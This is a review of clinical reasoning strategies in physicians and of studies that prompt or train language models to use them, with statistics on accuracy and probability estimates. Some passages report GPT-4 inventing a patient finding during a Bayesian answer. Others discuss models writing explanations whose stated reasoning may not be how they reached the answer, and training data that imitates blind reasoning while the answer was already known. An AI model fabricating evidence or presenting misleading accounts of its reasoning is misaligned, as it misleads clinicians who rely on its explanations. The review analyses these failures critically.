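Practising physiotherapists and occupational therapists also test hypotheses. *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists* (Schultz, Virgara and colleagues, 2026) excluded students from its review, and hypothetico-deductive reasoning was still one of the two strategies that studies reported most often. Apart from three surveys, the studies had between one and 33 participants, and the review did not assess their quality.

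### Assigning a strategy to kidney specialists

Researchers can avoid the problem of familiar cases by telling people which strategy to use. Bass and colleagues did this with nine kidney specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, and six residents in the same specialty, in Calgary and Glasgow.

Everyone worked through the same ten cases, based on real patients. They first saw only the main complaint or test result, the patient's age and sex, any risk factors and the clinical setting, and had to commit to a diagnosis. They then received the remaining information along with one of two instructions, each used for five cases. For hypothetico-deductive reasoning, they listed possible diagnoses and noted what fitted each, what didn't and what was missing, much as Mamede's residents had done. For scheme-inductive reasoning, they drew a tree of causes for the patient's problem and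 used it to analyse the information. Each case came with one instruction in half of the booklets and with the other instruction in the other half.

The specialists improved from 31% to 66% between the first and final diagnosis, and the residents from 40% to 70%. Bass and colleagues attribute the improvement to the analysis. However, the participants also learned much more about each patient between the two diagnoses, and no group received the extra information without an instruction, so the experiment can't separate the effect of analysing from the effect of having the test results.

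The comparison between the two instructions doesn't have this weakness. The researchers report it as an odds ratio, here the odds of a correct final diagnosis with a scheme divided by the odds with hypothesis testing:

| Group | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5.69 | 1.59 to 20.33 |
| Specialists | 0.57 | 0.23 to 1.39 |

The residents' figures match 26 correct diagnoses out of 30 (87%) with schemes and 16 out of 30 (53%) with hypothesis testing. The specialists' odds ratio corresponds to roughly 59% correct with schemes and 72% with hypothesis testing. The ratio's confidence interval includes 1, so this difference may be due to chance. The interval also includes fairly large differences, so the experiment doesn't show that the two strategies work equally well for specialists.

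The abstract gives the residents' p-value as 0.07, which is almost certainly a mistake. That value would make their difference non-significant by the usual standard of 0.05, but the results section gives a value below 0.01, and the confidence interval, which excludes 1, implies about 0.007.

The abstract and results section also give different p-values for the test of whether the effect of strategy differed between the two groups: p = 0.02 and p < 0.01, respectively. The two odds ratios and their intervals imply about 0.004. All three values suggest a real difference between the groups. But these calculations treat the residents' 60 answers as if they came from 60 people rather than six, so the p-values may make the result look more certain than it is.

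When the researchers asked for a scheme, the specialists gave neither a scheme nor an equivalent set of rules in 70% of cases, compared with 3% for the residents. Everyone followed the instructions for hypothesis testing. When the researchers regrouped the answers by the strategy people had actually used, the odds ratio was 5.15 for the residents and 0.65 for the specialists. This comparison loses much of the benefit of random assignment, because the specialists had in effect chosen when to draw a scheme.

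Bass and colleagues suggest that residents are used to schemes because they have to justify each diagnosis to a supervisor. Specialists rarely need to, so they may find it easier to recall earlier diagnoses than rules. Another possibility is that the difference reflects when the two groups trained rather than how long they had practised. Calgary gives its medical students diagnostic schemes for each type of complaint, and some of the residents may have learned kidney disease that way when the older specialists had not.

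The Calgary group had expected schemes to be the better strategy for both groups. After this experiment, they concluded that neither strategy is consistently better and that general advice on solving clinical problems makes little sense.

### Recognising first, then checking

Other researchers have tested instructions that combine strategies. Eva describes an experiment in which psychology undergraduates learned to read heart tracings. One group was told to trust a feeling that a tracing resembled an earlier one, but also to consider its specific features to avoid "jumping the gun". A second group received only the advice about resemblance, and a third only the advice about features. The first group was the most accurate, and the other two did about equally well.

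As in the 1999 experiments with heart tracings, a first guess probably showed the beginners where to look. They could then check the features and notice if a resemblance was misleading. Eva concludes that recognition usually dominates at the start of a case and analysis during testing. McLaughlin reaches a similar conclusion about novices learning to identify wildlife, for whom training in analysis complemented training in recognition.

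These participants were complete beginners, and more analysis doesn't always help experienced physicians. In a 2004 study that McLaughlin describes, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman gave physicians photographs of skin diseases with a full list of features, including some that pointed away from the correct diagnosis. The experienced physicians became less accurate. In a later experiment, they became more accurate when the list was shorter and every feature on it supported the correct diagnosis. The shorter list gave away part of the answer, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of analysis. But the first result suggests that a full list of features can distract a physician who would otherwise have recognised the disease.

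Undergraduates who followed the combined instruction well would have used both case recognition and hypothesis testing on every tracing, so a judge who had to choose the predominant strategy would be measuring which one they talked about more.

### When specialists go back to mechanisms

A study of very difficult kidney cases later gave some support to the 1990 conjecture that experts return to basic science when a problem is hard. Expert nephrologists used far more basic science than novices did. But the study didn't compare hard cases with easy ones, so kidney disease may simply be a field in which experts always use a lot of biology. Norman observes that part of a nephrologist's expertise is untangling complicated relationships among laboratory results. He adds that nephrology is unusual because some studies of it have linked expertise to a good memory for a patient's numbers. McLaughlin's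 specialists used relevant biology in most cases, and those cases can't have been very difficult for them, because they got 87% right.

An experiment by Verkoeijen and colleagues is closer to a direct test. According to McLaughlin, they gave internists and students laboratory results from patients with salt disturbances, with or without a description of the patient. The internists analysed the results more when the description was missing. A description such as "a marathon runner who collapsed after drinking several litres of water" might bring a diagnosis to mind immediately, while a sodium level alone gives the physician little to recognise. So experienced physicians can reason differently when they are given different information, even if their knowledge of the disease stays the same.

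Removing a description makes a case less recognisable, but it also removes evidence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of unfamiliar presentation and uncertainty, and few other studies in this field separate them.

### Uncertainty that experience doesn't remove

Students are often uncertain because they don't know enough medicine. But a physician with 30 years of experience may be almost as uncertain about a patient who has had stomach pain and diarrhoea for one day, because the findings that would distinguish a viral infection from something more serious haven't appeared yet.

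For *Diagnostic strategies used in primary care*, six family doctors with between four and 29 years of experience each recorded how they had diagnosed 50 new patients. After every consultation, they chose from a list of strategies that a group of doctors and researchers had agreed on. In fewer than half of the cases, they reached a diagnosis that was certain enough without further testing. In about a quarter of consultations, they tried a treatment to see if it worked or waited to see how the illness developed. For some patients, they never settled on a diagnosis.

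Trying a treatment and waiting can both be slow ways to test a hypothesis, though neither is on the five-way list. Viral gastroenteritis, for example, should improve within a week or two. A doctor who suspects it and tells the patient to come back if they don't improve is testing that diagnosis.

The doctors also described a strategy for dangerous diseases that are unlikely but easy to miss. For each common complaint, the doctor learns a short list of serious causes and rules them out every time, even if nothing about the patient suggests them. With a headache, the likely causes are tension and migraine, but the doctor also checks for bleeding around the brain, inflamed arteries in the temple and extremely high blood pressure. This differs from ordinary hypothesis testing because the candidate diagnoses come from the list instead of the patient's findings. Some of the six doctors used this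 strategy, while others avoided it or had not heard of it.

These records can't show whether uncertainty caused the doctors to choose a strategy. Each doctor saw different patients, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the doctor from that of the patient, although they thought the patients mattered more. The doctors also reported their strategies from memory and probably left some out. Few recognised that they used probabilistic reasoning, but a doctor can consider how common a disease is without thinking of it as probability.

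Irving and Holden argue in *The time-efficiency principle* (2013) that seeing a patient again is the best diagnostic strategy where serious disease is rare. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 patients with a certain complaint have a serious disease. After two weeks, nine of these 10 are still ill, and so are 99 of the other 990. The doctor can now test 108 people instead of 1,000, and the chance of serious disease among them has risen from 1% to about 8%.

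Waiting can harm the patients with the serious disease in this example. One of the ten feels better and may not return, and the other nine start treatment two weeks late. That delay may be acceptable for a slowly developing disease but not for the breathless woman, who could die of a clot within hours. The strategy therefore depends as much on how long a physician can safely remain uncertain as on how uncertain the physician is.

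### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Willis (2026), in *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary care*, proposes a way to measure how uncertain a diagnosis is. It uses entropy, a quantity that the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s to study communication:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of diagnosis $i$, and the result is in bits. If four diagnoses are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. If one diagnosis is certain, the entropy is 0.

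In Willis's example, a doctor begins with four equally likely diagnoses and learns that the patient's chest pain comes on with exertion. The probability of one diagnosis rises to 70%, and the other three fall to 10% each. Entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.36, so the information gain is 0.64 bits. A doctor could in principle choose the next question or test by its expected gain, which addresses the gap that Fieschi and Gouvernet saw in Ledley and Lusted's scheme.

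Willis illustrates the benefit with a 42-year-old woman who has had a dry cough for six months. A chest X-ray, blood tests, a diary of her breathing and two trial treatments leave the doctor nearly as uncertain as before. The doctor then learns more by asking what makes the cough vary. Exercise and cold air make it worse, which points to asthma.

Entropy can mislead when it is used to judge a single test result. Willis writes that a test which raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 70% carries far more information than one which raises it from 10% to 13%, which is true in the ordinary sense. But a physician who thinks a disease is 10% likely is fairly sure that the patient doesn't have it, and at 70% the physician is less sure either way. Entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, so by Willis's own definition the information gain is negative. The result was still valuable because it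 corrected the physician's mistaken confidence. The average gain over all the results a test might give can never be negative, so entropy is better for choosing a test than for judging a result the physician already has.

Willis also stresses that rare findings carry more information than common ones, but a rare finding may not help distinguish between the diagnoses. About one patient in twenty coughs up blood, so this finding carries about 4.3 bits on Willis's scale. It hardly changes the probability of a clot, though, if it is just as rare in people without one.

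Willis presents the framework as a way to understand existing strategies, not as a new strategy, and reports no data on what physicians do. Still, the framework helps explain why strategies might change with uncertainty. When one diagnosis dominates from the start, recognition may be enough. When several are about equally likely, the physician gains more by looking for a finding that distinguishes them.

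To test this idea directly, researchers would show the same physicians the same patient at different stages of an illness and record how their strategy changed. They would also need typical cases in which the diagnosis is uncertain, such as the first day of an ordinary infection, and unusual cases in which it is certain, such as a rare disease that a single sign identifies.

### Strategy and conditions

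In the table below, "experimental" means researchers controlled the condition or the instruction, "observational" means they recorded what people did, and "assumed" means the claim is plausible or widely repeated but untested in the studies covered here. Typicality is the least consistent of the three conditions because researchers have often studied difficult cases instead of atypical ones.

| Strategy | Experience | Typicality of the case | Uncertainty |
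|---|---|---|---|
| Case recognition | More frequent in specialists than students in gastroenterology (observational) | Resemblance to an earlier case helps with typical and atypical skin diseases (experimental) | Less useful when several diagnoses fit equally well (assumed) |
| Hypothetico-deductive | More frequent in students in gastroenterology, but in specialists in psychiatry (observational) | Students used it most on the complex diarrhoea questions (observational) | Useful for separating a few close candidates (assumed) |
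| Scheme-inductive | Residents did better with it than with hypothesis testing, with no clear difference for specialists (experimental) | Used when recognition fails (assumed) | Useful for narrowing down a broad range of causes (assumed) |
| Forward chaining and other reasoning from mechanisms | First-year students depended on mechanisms more than specialists did (observational) | Expert nephrologists used more basic science than novices on very difficult cases (observational) | Internists analysed laboratory results more without a description of the patient (experimental) |
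| Algorithmic | Most helpful to people with little experience of a problem (assumed) | Unreliable for patients unlike those the chart was tested on (assumed) | Most helpful for ruling out one dangerous disease (assumed) |
| Probabilistic | Few of six family doctors, with 4 to 29 years of experience, recognised using it (observational) | Corrects for the pull of a striking but misleading resemblance (assumed) | Most helpful when no finding is decisive (assumed) |

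## Instructing language models to reason as physicians do, from 2023

Bass and colleagues told kidney specialists which strategy to use on each case. Researchers can do the same with a language model by changing its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) reported an early test of this in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models have long since replaced these two, so the scores don't measure what current models can do, but the comparison between prompts is still informative.

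The researchers took diagnosis questions from the American medical licensing exam and removed the answer options. They used 518 questions for GPT-3.5 and 498 for GPT-4, which returned errors on the other 20. Each prompt had a one-sentence instruction and two solved examples. One was about a woman with a fat embolism (fat from the bone marrow blocking small blood vessels) after hip surgery, and the other was about a man with Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack.

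An ordinary prompt asked only for step-by-step deduction. Four others each asked for a kind of reasoning that roughly matches one of the five strategies:

| Prompt | Nearest strategy | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step | None in particular | 46% | 76% |
| Intuitive: use associations between findings and diseases | Case recognition | 48% | 77% |
| Differential: list candidates, then choose | Hypothetico-deductive | 38% | 78% |
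| Analytic: work out the disturbed physiology | Forward chaining | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian: revise a starting probability | Probabilistic | 42% | 72% |

No prompt included instructions for algorithmic reasoning, although it would be the easiest strategy to check because a reader could compare every step with the chart.

The prompts match the strategies only loosely. The analytic prompt's first example names fat emboli as a possible cause in its opening sentence, then explains how they would produce the woman's confusion and the spots on her skin. This reasoning runs from disease to findings, the opposite of forward chaining. The intuitive prompt asks for step-by-step deduction, but recognition doesn't proceed in steps, and the prompt's examples mention no earlier patient. A model could copy these examples closely without using the strategy the prompt is supposed to represent.

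Savage and colleagues expected the four special prompts to beat the ordinary one, but none clearly did. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the differential and analytic prompts. GPT-4 did not differ significantly with any of the four, but these estimates are fairly uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 points worse than the ordinary prompt to 6.7 points better for the differential prompt, and from 9.1 points worse to 1.2 points better for the Bayesian prompt. On about 300 harder cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 got 38% right with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential one.

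GPT-3.5 got only 31% of the exam questions right when the prompt included neither solved examples nor an instruction to work in steps. So the prompt can matter a lot, even if the choice of strategy matters less. While developing the prompts, the researchers found that GPT-3.5 did better with one strategy at a time than with several combined. The undergraduates who learned to read heart tracings did best with a combination, so advice that helps people may not help a model.

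### Checking a Bayesian answer

Savage and colleagues printed GPT-4's answers to one exam question in their 2023 preprint. In the question, a 30-year-old woman with asthma has had a fever, a dry cough and chest discomfort for three days. She was hiking in Mississippi ten days ago. Fluid washed out of her lungs contains immune cells full of a dimorphic fungus, which can grow as a mould or a yeast. The correct diagnosis is histoplasmosis, a fungal infection found along the Mississippi River, and GPT-4 reached it with all five prompts.

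With the Bayesian prompt, GPT-4 wrote a series of rising probabilities without giving the likelihood ratios that would justify them. Using the odds form of Bayes' rule, a reader can calculate each ratio by dividing the odds after a finding by the odds before it. A rise from 10% to 20%, for example, takes the odds from 0.11 to 0.25, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.25.

| Evidence in GPT-4's answer | Before | After | Implied likelihood ratio |
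|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough and chest discomfort | 10% | 20% | 2.25 |
| Her mother takes methotrexate | 20% | 25% | 1.33 |
| Her inhaler has not helped | 25% | 30% | 1.29 |
| Fungus in the lung fluid | 30% | 80% | 9.3 |

GPT-4 made up the inhaler's failure. The question mentions only that the woman uses an inhaler for her asthma. Her mother's methotrexate is in the question but is irrelevant, because the drug can weaken only the mother's defences against infection. GPT-4 wrote that the methotrexate "doesn't directly imply histoplasmosis" but raised the probability anyway.

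GPT-4's starting probability of about 10%, which it based on the hike, is also doubtful. It is far too high for hikers in general. It might be reasonable for hikers who see a physician about a cough and fever, but then the next step counts those symptoms a second time.

Finding the fungus should have raised the probability of histoplasmosis much more. A ratio of 9.3 means that people with histoplasmosis are only about nine times as likely as other patients to have this finding, but hardly anyone with an ordinary chest infection would have it. GPT-4 added that the final probability might be higher than 80%, so 9.3 is a minimum.

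The strength of this evidence depends on the alternatives. The fungus nearly rules out a viral infection, but it does little to distinguish histoplasmosis from blastomycosis, which is caused by another dimorphic fungus. Given the same Bayesian prompt, GPT-3.5 wrote a similar series of probabilities for blastomycosis, from 1% to 60%. A proper calculation would compare the two diseases, but each answer follows the probability of only one, so neither explains why the other fungus is less likely.

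Removing the two worthless steps lowers GPT-4's final figure from 80% to 70% and leaves the diagnosis unchanged. GPT-4 doesn't seem to have used the numbers to find the diagnosis, although one example can't establish that.

The solved examples in the prompt may be partly to blame, because they gave GPT-4 no correct Bayesian calculation to follow. One raises the probability of a fat embolism from 0.05% to 5% because of spots on the skin, without giving a source for the implied likelihood ratio of about 105. The other gives a final probability for a heart attack but then concludes that the patient has Dressler syndrome.

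### What similar scores can show

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why GPT-4 scored about the same with every prompt. It may work so differently from a physician that physicians' strategies don't help it. It may find the diagnosis in some other way and then write an explanation in the requested style. Or it may already have been as accurate as the case descriptions allowed.

GPT-4's low score on the journal cases counts against the last explanation. In Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of 143 cases from the same journal. The two studies used different sets of cases and different scoring, but GPT-4 probably had room to improve. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

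A model could also get similar scores with two prompts by answering different questions correctly. If it gets 76% of questions right with one prompt and 78% with the other, the share it gets right with both could be anywhere from 54% to 76%. A large overlap would suggest that the prompts changed mainly the wording of its responses, and a small one that they changed how it arrived at its answers.

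Bass and colleagues could tell when a kidney specialist had ignored the instruction to draw a scheme, because the booklet contained none. But a language model can write in the requested format even if that format didn't help it choose the answer.

Savage and colleagues wrote in their preprint that GPT-4 could "perform" clinical reasoning processes. In the published paper, they wrote instead that it could "imitate" them but "cannot apply clinical reasoning like a human". The second claim also goes beyond the data, because similar scores don't show that GPT-4 failed to use the strategies. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, found surprisingly few studies of how medical language models reason, as opposed to how often they are right.

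A written explanation may still help a physician decide whether to trust an answer. Savage and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4's explanations and found false logic in 65% of those that led to a wrong answer and 18% of those that led to a right one. An error in the explanation therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 for a wrong answer. If 23% of answers are wrong, finding an error in an explanation raises the probability that its answer is wrong to about 52%, and finding none lowers it to about 11%. These figures may be optimistic, because a physician has to know the subject well enough to notice the error, and a checker who already knows that an answer is wrong may look harder for one.

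Other researchers have continued to write prompts of this kind. *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities* (2024) reports an improvement on a radiology journal's quiz cases. Like an equal score, a higher score doesn't show which reasoning strategy the model used.

### Asking models for probabilities

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word. It may be likely to write "pneumonia" because the word is common in medical texts. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) argues that the probability of the word isn't the same as the probability that a patient has pneumonia. Researchers therefore usually ask the model to state a probability for the diagnosis.

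Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 the same cases that Daniel Morgan had given to 553 practitioners. They ran each case 100 times, because the model's answers vary. A year later, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, repeated the test with o1-preview. The table shows the median estimates:

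| Disease and stage | Research | Practitioners | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before X-ray | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| After a negative result | 10–19% | 50% | 25% | 29% |
| Breast cancer, before mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| After a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| After a negative result | under 0.05% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
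| Reduced blood flow to the heart, before stress test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
| After a negative result | 0.4–2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Urinary infection, before culture | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| After a positive result | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| After a negative result | 0–0.1% | 5% | 5% | 1% |

Both models did much better than the practitioners on breast cancer. On the stress test, GPT-4 started with an estimate in the right range but revised it poorly. It treated a positive result as if its likelihood ratio were about 86, whereas the research figures imply a ratio between 2 and 3, and even the practitioners' estimates implied only about 21. GPT-4's median estimate also rose after a negative result, from 2.5% to 5%, which is inconsistent because positive and negative results can't both make a disease more likely. The ratio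 implied by o1-preview's estimates for a positive result was about 2.3, within the research range.

The urinary case had misleading wording that suggested an infection, but the patient had bacteria in the urine without symptoms. Some practitioners recognised this, but GPT-4 did not. The high estimates from o1-preview suggest that it made the same mistake. Better arithmetic wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in identifying the condition, before any calculation.

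Rodman and colleagues report that GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' before testing and after negative results. Part of this advantage comes from consistency, since a hundred runs of one model will tend to agree more than 553 people do. That agreement doesn't make the model's typical estimate better. In the urinary case before the culture, GPT-4's median was further from the truth than the practitioners' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller because some practitioners guessed very high.

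A fifth question was purely statistical and much like the one Casscells had asked in 1978. The correct answer was 2%. GPT-4's median answer was 2%, and the practitioners' was 95%. GPT-4 could therefore do the calculation when the question supplied the numbers, although it may have seen this well-known problem during training.

Brodeur and colleagues noted in 2026 that newer models had already replaced o1-preview. Some later work asks models for probabilities without any written reasoning that could be labeled. One prompt in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tells the model to use "proper Bayesian reasoning" about a patient but to write only two probabilities, so researchers can judge the instruction only by whether those probabilities improve.

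In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) tested how eight openly available models revise an estimate as a patient's condition changes. The models were small by the standards of 2026, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients to estimate each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within 24 hours.

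In one experiment, the researchers kept the patient's data the same and changed only the earlier estimate shown to their main model, Qwen3-8B. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points on average. Using an earlier estimate can be reasonable, because it may contain information that the current data lack, but the models did worse with it. When Qwen3-8B saw its own previous estimate, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. The average error rose in all eight models, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Prompts telling Qwen3-8B to consider the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier figure, didn't solve the problem.

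Qwen3-8B did the task only slightly better than chance. Given one patient who would need a ventilator and one who wouldn't, it would rank them correctly about 54% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that a number in the prompt can shift the model's next number towards it, but weaker evidence about how a model that predicts well would revise its estimates.

### Training a model on physicians' strategies

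Some developers have tried to train a model to use the strategies instead of asking for them in a prompt. At the Chinese company JD Health, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Citrus*, starting from existing models with about 70 billion parameters. They used different stages of training for case recognition and hypothetico-deductive reasoning.

For case recognition, they continued the model's basic training in predicting text, using about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 30% of this text was medical, including textbooks and guidelines. They reasoned that a model trained on enough medical text will learn which findings and diseases go together, as a physician does from experience.

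For hypothetico-deductive reasoning, the researchers had to produce examples for the model to imitate. One copy of a language model, the "reasoning expert", lists the known facts, proposes diagnoses and tries to build a logical path from the facts to each one. A second copy, the "reflection expert", criticises each path. The two copies repeat this until they have discussed every candidate diagnosis, then rank them and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, they ask for more information and start again.

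When Wang and colleagues used this procedure to make training examples, they gave the reflection expert the correct answer and had it steer the reasoning expert towards it. Another model then rewrote the discussion as one person's train of thought, with linking words such as "therefore" and "wait". The result reads like a physician testing hypotheses without knowing the answer, although the reflection expert had it from the start.

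The trained model then answered each practice question 20 times. The researchers kept questions with both right and wrong answers and trained the model to prefer a right one, using another model's ratings of the reasoning to help choose the examples. The scores below are for the version built on Meta's Llama 3.1, on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions:

| Stage | MedQA score |
|---|---|
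| Llama 3.1 before any of this training | 49.0% |
| After medical reading and general instructions | 77.1% |
| After 60,000 examples of hypothesis testing | 84.1% |
| After training on right and wrong answers | 88.9% |

The later stages clearly helped on this exam, but some of the gain may come from practice with it, since the practice questions came from MedQA and similar collections. The gain was smaller on the health questions of another test, MMLU-Pro, where Citrus scored 67.5% and Meta's own instruction-trained version of Llama scored 64.7%.

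The stages don't isolate the effect of the two strategies either. Wang and colleagues report no version without the extra medical reading, so its contribution is unknown. It may have been small, because Meta's version scored 78.4% on MedQA without it, slightly more than Citrus did after the general instructions. They also didn't train a version on equally long examples of some other strategy, so the improvement may have come from long worked solutions of any kind.

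Research on physicians also casts doubt on the division between pattern recognition and hypothetico-deductive reasoning, because physicians' first hypotheses often come from recognition. Similarly, the reasoning expert's candidate diagnoses probably come from associations learned during earlier training. The two labels therefore describe what the developers wanted each stage to teach, and no experiment tested whether the model learned to diagnose that way.

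### Leaving the probabilities to another program

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) built MoBayes, a system in which a language model talks to the patient but a separate program calculates the probabilities.

The program has a table much like the one Warner and colleagues made in 1961. For one test, the table covers 49 diseases and 314 findings, with figures from about a million artificial patient records. The language model extracts findings from the patient's opening complaint, and the program updates the probability of each disease. The program then chooses the question expected to reduce entropy the most, entropy being the measure of uncertainty that Willis applies to primary care. The model puts the question into ordinary language and converts the patient's reply into a value for the table. This repeats until the probability of one disease passes a set threshold. If none does within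 the permitted number of questions, the system gives no diagnosis.

Patients often give uncertain answers, so each reply also gets a confidence weight $c$ between 0 and 1. The program replaces the usual probability of a finding with:

$$L = c \times P(\text{finding} \mid \text{disease}) + (1 - c)$$

Suppose that 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of patients with a lung clot have a fever. A definite "yes" has a weight of 1 and favours pneumonia by 4 to 1. "I think so" has a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.9 for pneumonia and 0.6 for a clot, so it favours pneumonia by only 1.5 to 1.

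Kesmen and colleagues compared MoBayes with Savage's differential and Bayesian prompts, which they adapted for conversations. All the systems used the same small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and questioned 100 simulated patients in each of three tests. The table gives the share of patients whom each system diagnosed correctly:

| Method | Artificial records, simulator 1 | Artificial records, simulator 2 | Patients from exam questions |
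|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step prompt | 52% | 41% | 71% |
| Differential prompt | 42% | 37% | 40% |
| Bayesian prompt | 60% | 41% | 63% |
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% | 70% |

The Bayesian prompt had the lowest score with GPT-4 but beat the differential prompt in all three of these tests, so the ranking of strategies changes across models and tasks. Such a ranking can also be misleading. With the exam patients, the prompts seem to have changed how often the model committed to a diagnosis more than how often it was right when it did. Its committed diagnoses were right 78% of the time with the differential prompt and 77% with the Bayesian one. Dividing the overall scores by these figures shows that it committed in about half of the cases with the differential prompt and about four-fifths with the Bayesian one.

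MoBayes had a large advantage on the artificial records, partly because its table came from the same collection as the test patients. For the exam patients, GPT-5.4-nano itself supplied the figures in the table, and MoBayes did about as well as the ordinary prompt, while another system reached 80%. In another experiment, a larger model supplied both the table and the test patients. MoBayes used a cheaper model for the conversation, at about a tenth of the cost per token, and matched the larger model's accuracy when it committed to a diagnosis.

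The program multiplies probabilities as if findings were independent within each disease, the assumption that troubled Warner and colleagues. Artificial patients may fit that assumption better than real ones, depending on how their creators generated them.

"Probabilistic reasoning" accurately describes how MoBayes chooses a diagnosis, because anyone can inspect the starting probabilities and repeat each update. But the term applies only to the program with the table of probabilities, since GPT-5.4-nano just interprets replies and words the questions, and never receives the probabilities.

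The separation also limits MoBayes, which can't diagnose a disease missing from its table and, during questioning, discards anything that doesn't answer the current question. If the breathless woman answered a question about fever by saying that she had none but had just taken a long flight, MoBayes would record only the absence of fever.

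## Scoring models on cases sorted by strategy, 2026

Researchers can give a model cases that suit different reasoning strategies and see where it fails, instead of telling it how to reason. Bazoge and colleagues in Nantes published material for such a comparison in May 2026, although they mainly asked whether models diagnose better in English than in French.

The researchers used 180 vignettes from 16 specialties, each written in French and English. In 2024 and 2025 they gave both versions to five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4-Turbo, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, and BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. Each model answered each version once. Newer models have since replaced the four general-purpose ones.

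Two general practitioners scored every answer out of 18:

| Criterion | Points | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | 3 | The same diagnosis as the physicians' |
| Internal validity | 5 | Finding and interpreting everything relevant in the vignette, such as reading 38.5°C as a fever |
| External validity | 3 | Correct and useful medical knowledge from outside the vignette |
| Differential diagnosis | 1 | Relevant alternatives in a sensible order |
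| Logical structure | 4 | Coherent reasoning towards the correct diagnosis |
| Expression | 2 | No language errors |

The total is a poor measure of whether the diagnosis was right, because a fluent and coherent answer with the wrong diagnosis can still get 12 points. If a case calls for no alternatives, an answer automatically gets the point for differential diagnosis. The researchers think this may have inflated BioMistral's scores.

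Four of the five models did better in English, by an average of between 0.37 points (DeepSeek-R1) and 0.91 points (Llama-405B), while the overall difference for o3 was close to zero. Other studies also suggest that the gap depends on the model. *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026) compared English with Polish on a 24-point scale. Qwen2.5 did 6.7 points better in English, while GPT-5's scores were almost identical. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* covers ten languages, including French, but its vignettes came from templates filled with standard medical terms, which are probably easier to translate than ordinary case descriptions.

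### What the strategy label describes

Physicians gave each vignette one label, based on their own reference path to the diagnosis. They labelled 57 vignettes as case recognition, 55 as forward chaining, 37 as hypothetico-deductive, 17 as probabilistic and 14 as algorithmic.

Nobody classified the models' own answers by strategy. If o3 gets 18 points on an algorithmic vignette, it has given an excellent answer to a case that physicians would solve with an algorithm, but it may have reached that answer by recognising the disease.

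The answers differed in ways that a classification might have picked up. The researchers noticed that some models dismissed every alternative by citing findings the patient lacked, for example ruling out meningitis because there was no fever, while others listed all the possible diagnoses and eliminated them one by one. The scoring couldn't distinguish these approaches because differential diagnosis was worth a single point.

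It is also unclear whether other physicians would choose the same labels. The researchers' table of agreement covers the scores but not the labels. Their description of the dataset they released, DiagTrace, lists the vignettes, reference paths, expected diagnoses and scores, but no second set of labels, which would be needed to calculate agreement.

Disagreement over the labels seems likely, since physicians often mix strategies and the Calgary judges differed mostly over people who mixed them. Relabelling three of the 14 algorithmic vignettes would change about a fifth of the category.

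### Results by strategy

The table gives each model's median score in English. The number in brackets shows how much higher the model scored on average in English than in French. An asterisk means the researchers found that difference statistically significant.

| Strategy (vignettes) | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama-405B | BioMistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case recognition (57) | 18 (0.00) | 17 (0.20) | 17 (0.54*) | 16 (0.90*) | 9 (0.47) |
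| Forward chaining (55) | 18 (−0.17) | 16 (0.66*) | 17 (0.57*) | 16 (0.62*) | 8 (0.63) |
| Hypothetico-deductive (37) | 18 (0.14) | 16 (0.24) | 17 (0.31) | 17 (1.41*) | 10 (1.61*) |
| Probabilistic (17) | 18 (0.32) | 16 (0.15) | 17 (0.85) | 17 (0.26) | 9 (−0.12) |
| Algorithmic (14) | 18 (0.89*) | 16 (0.46) | 17 (0.00) | 16 (1.61*) | 8.5 (1.50) |

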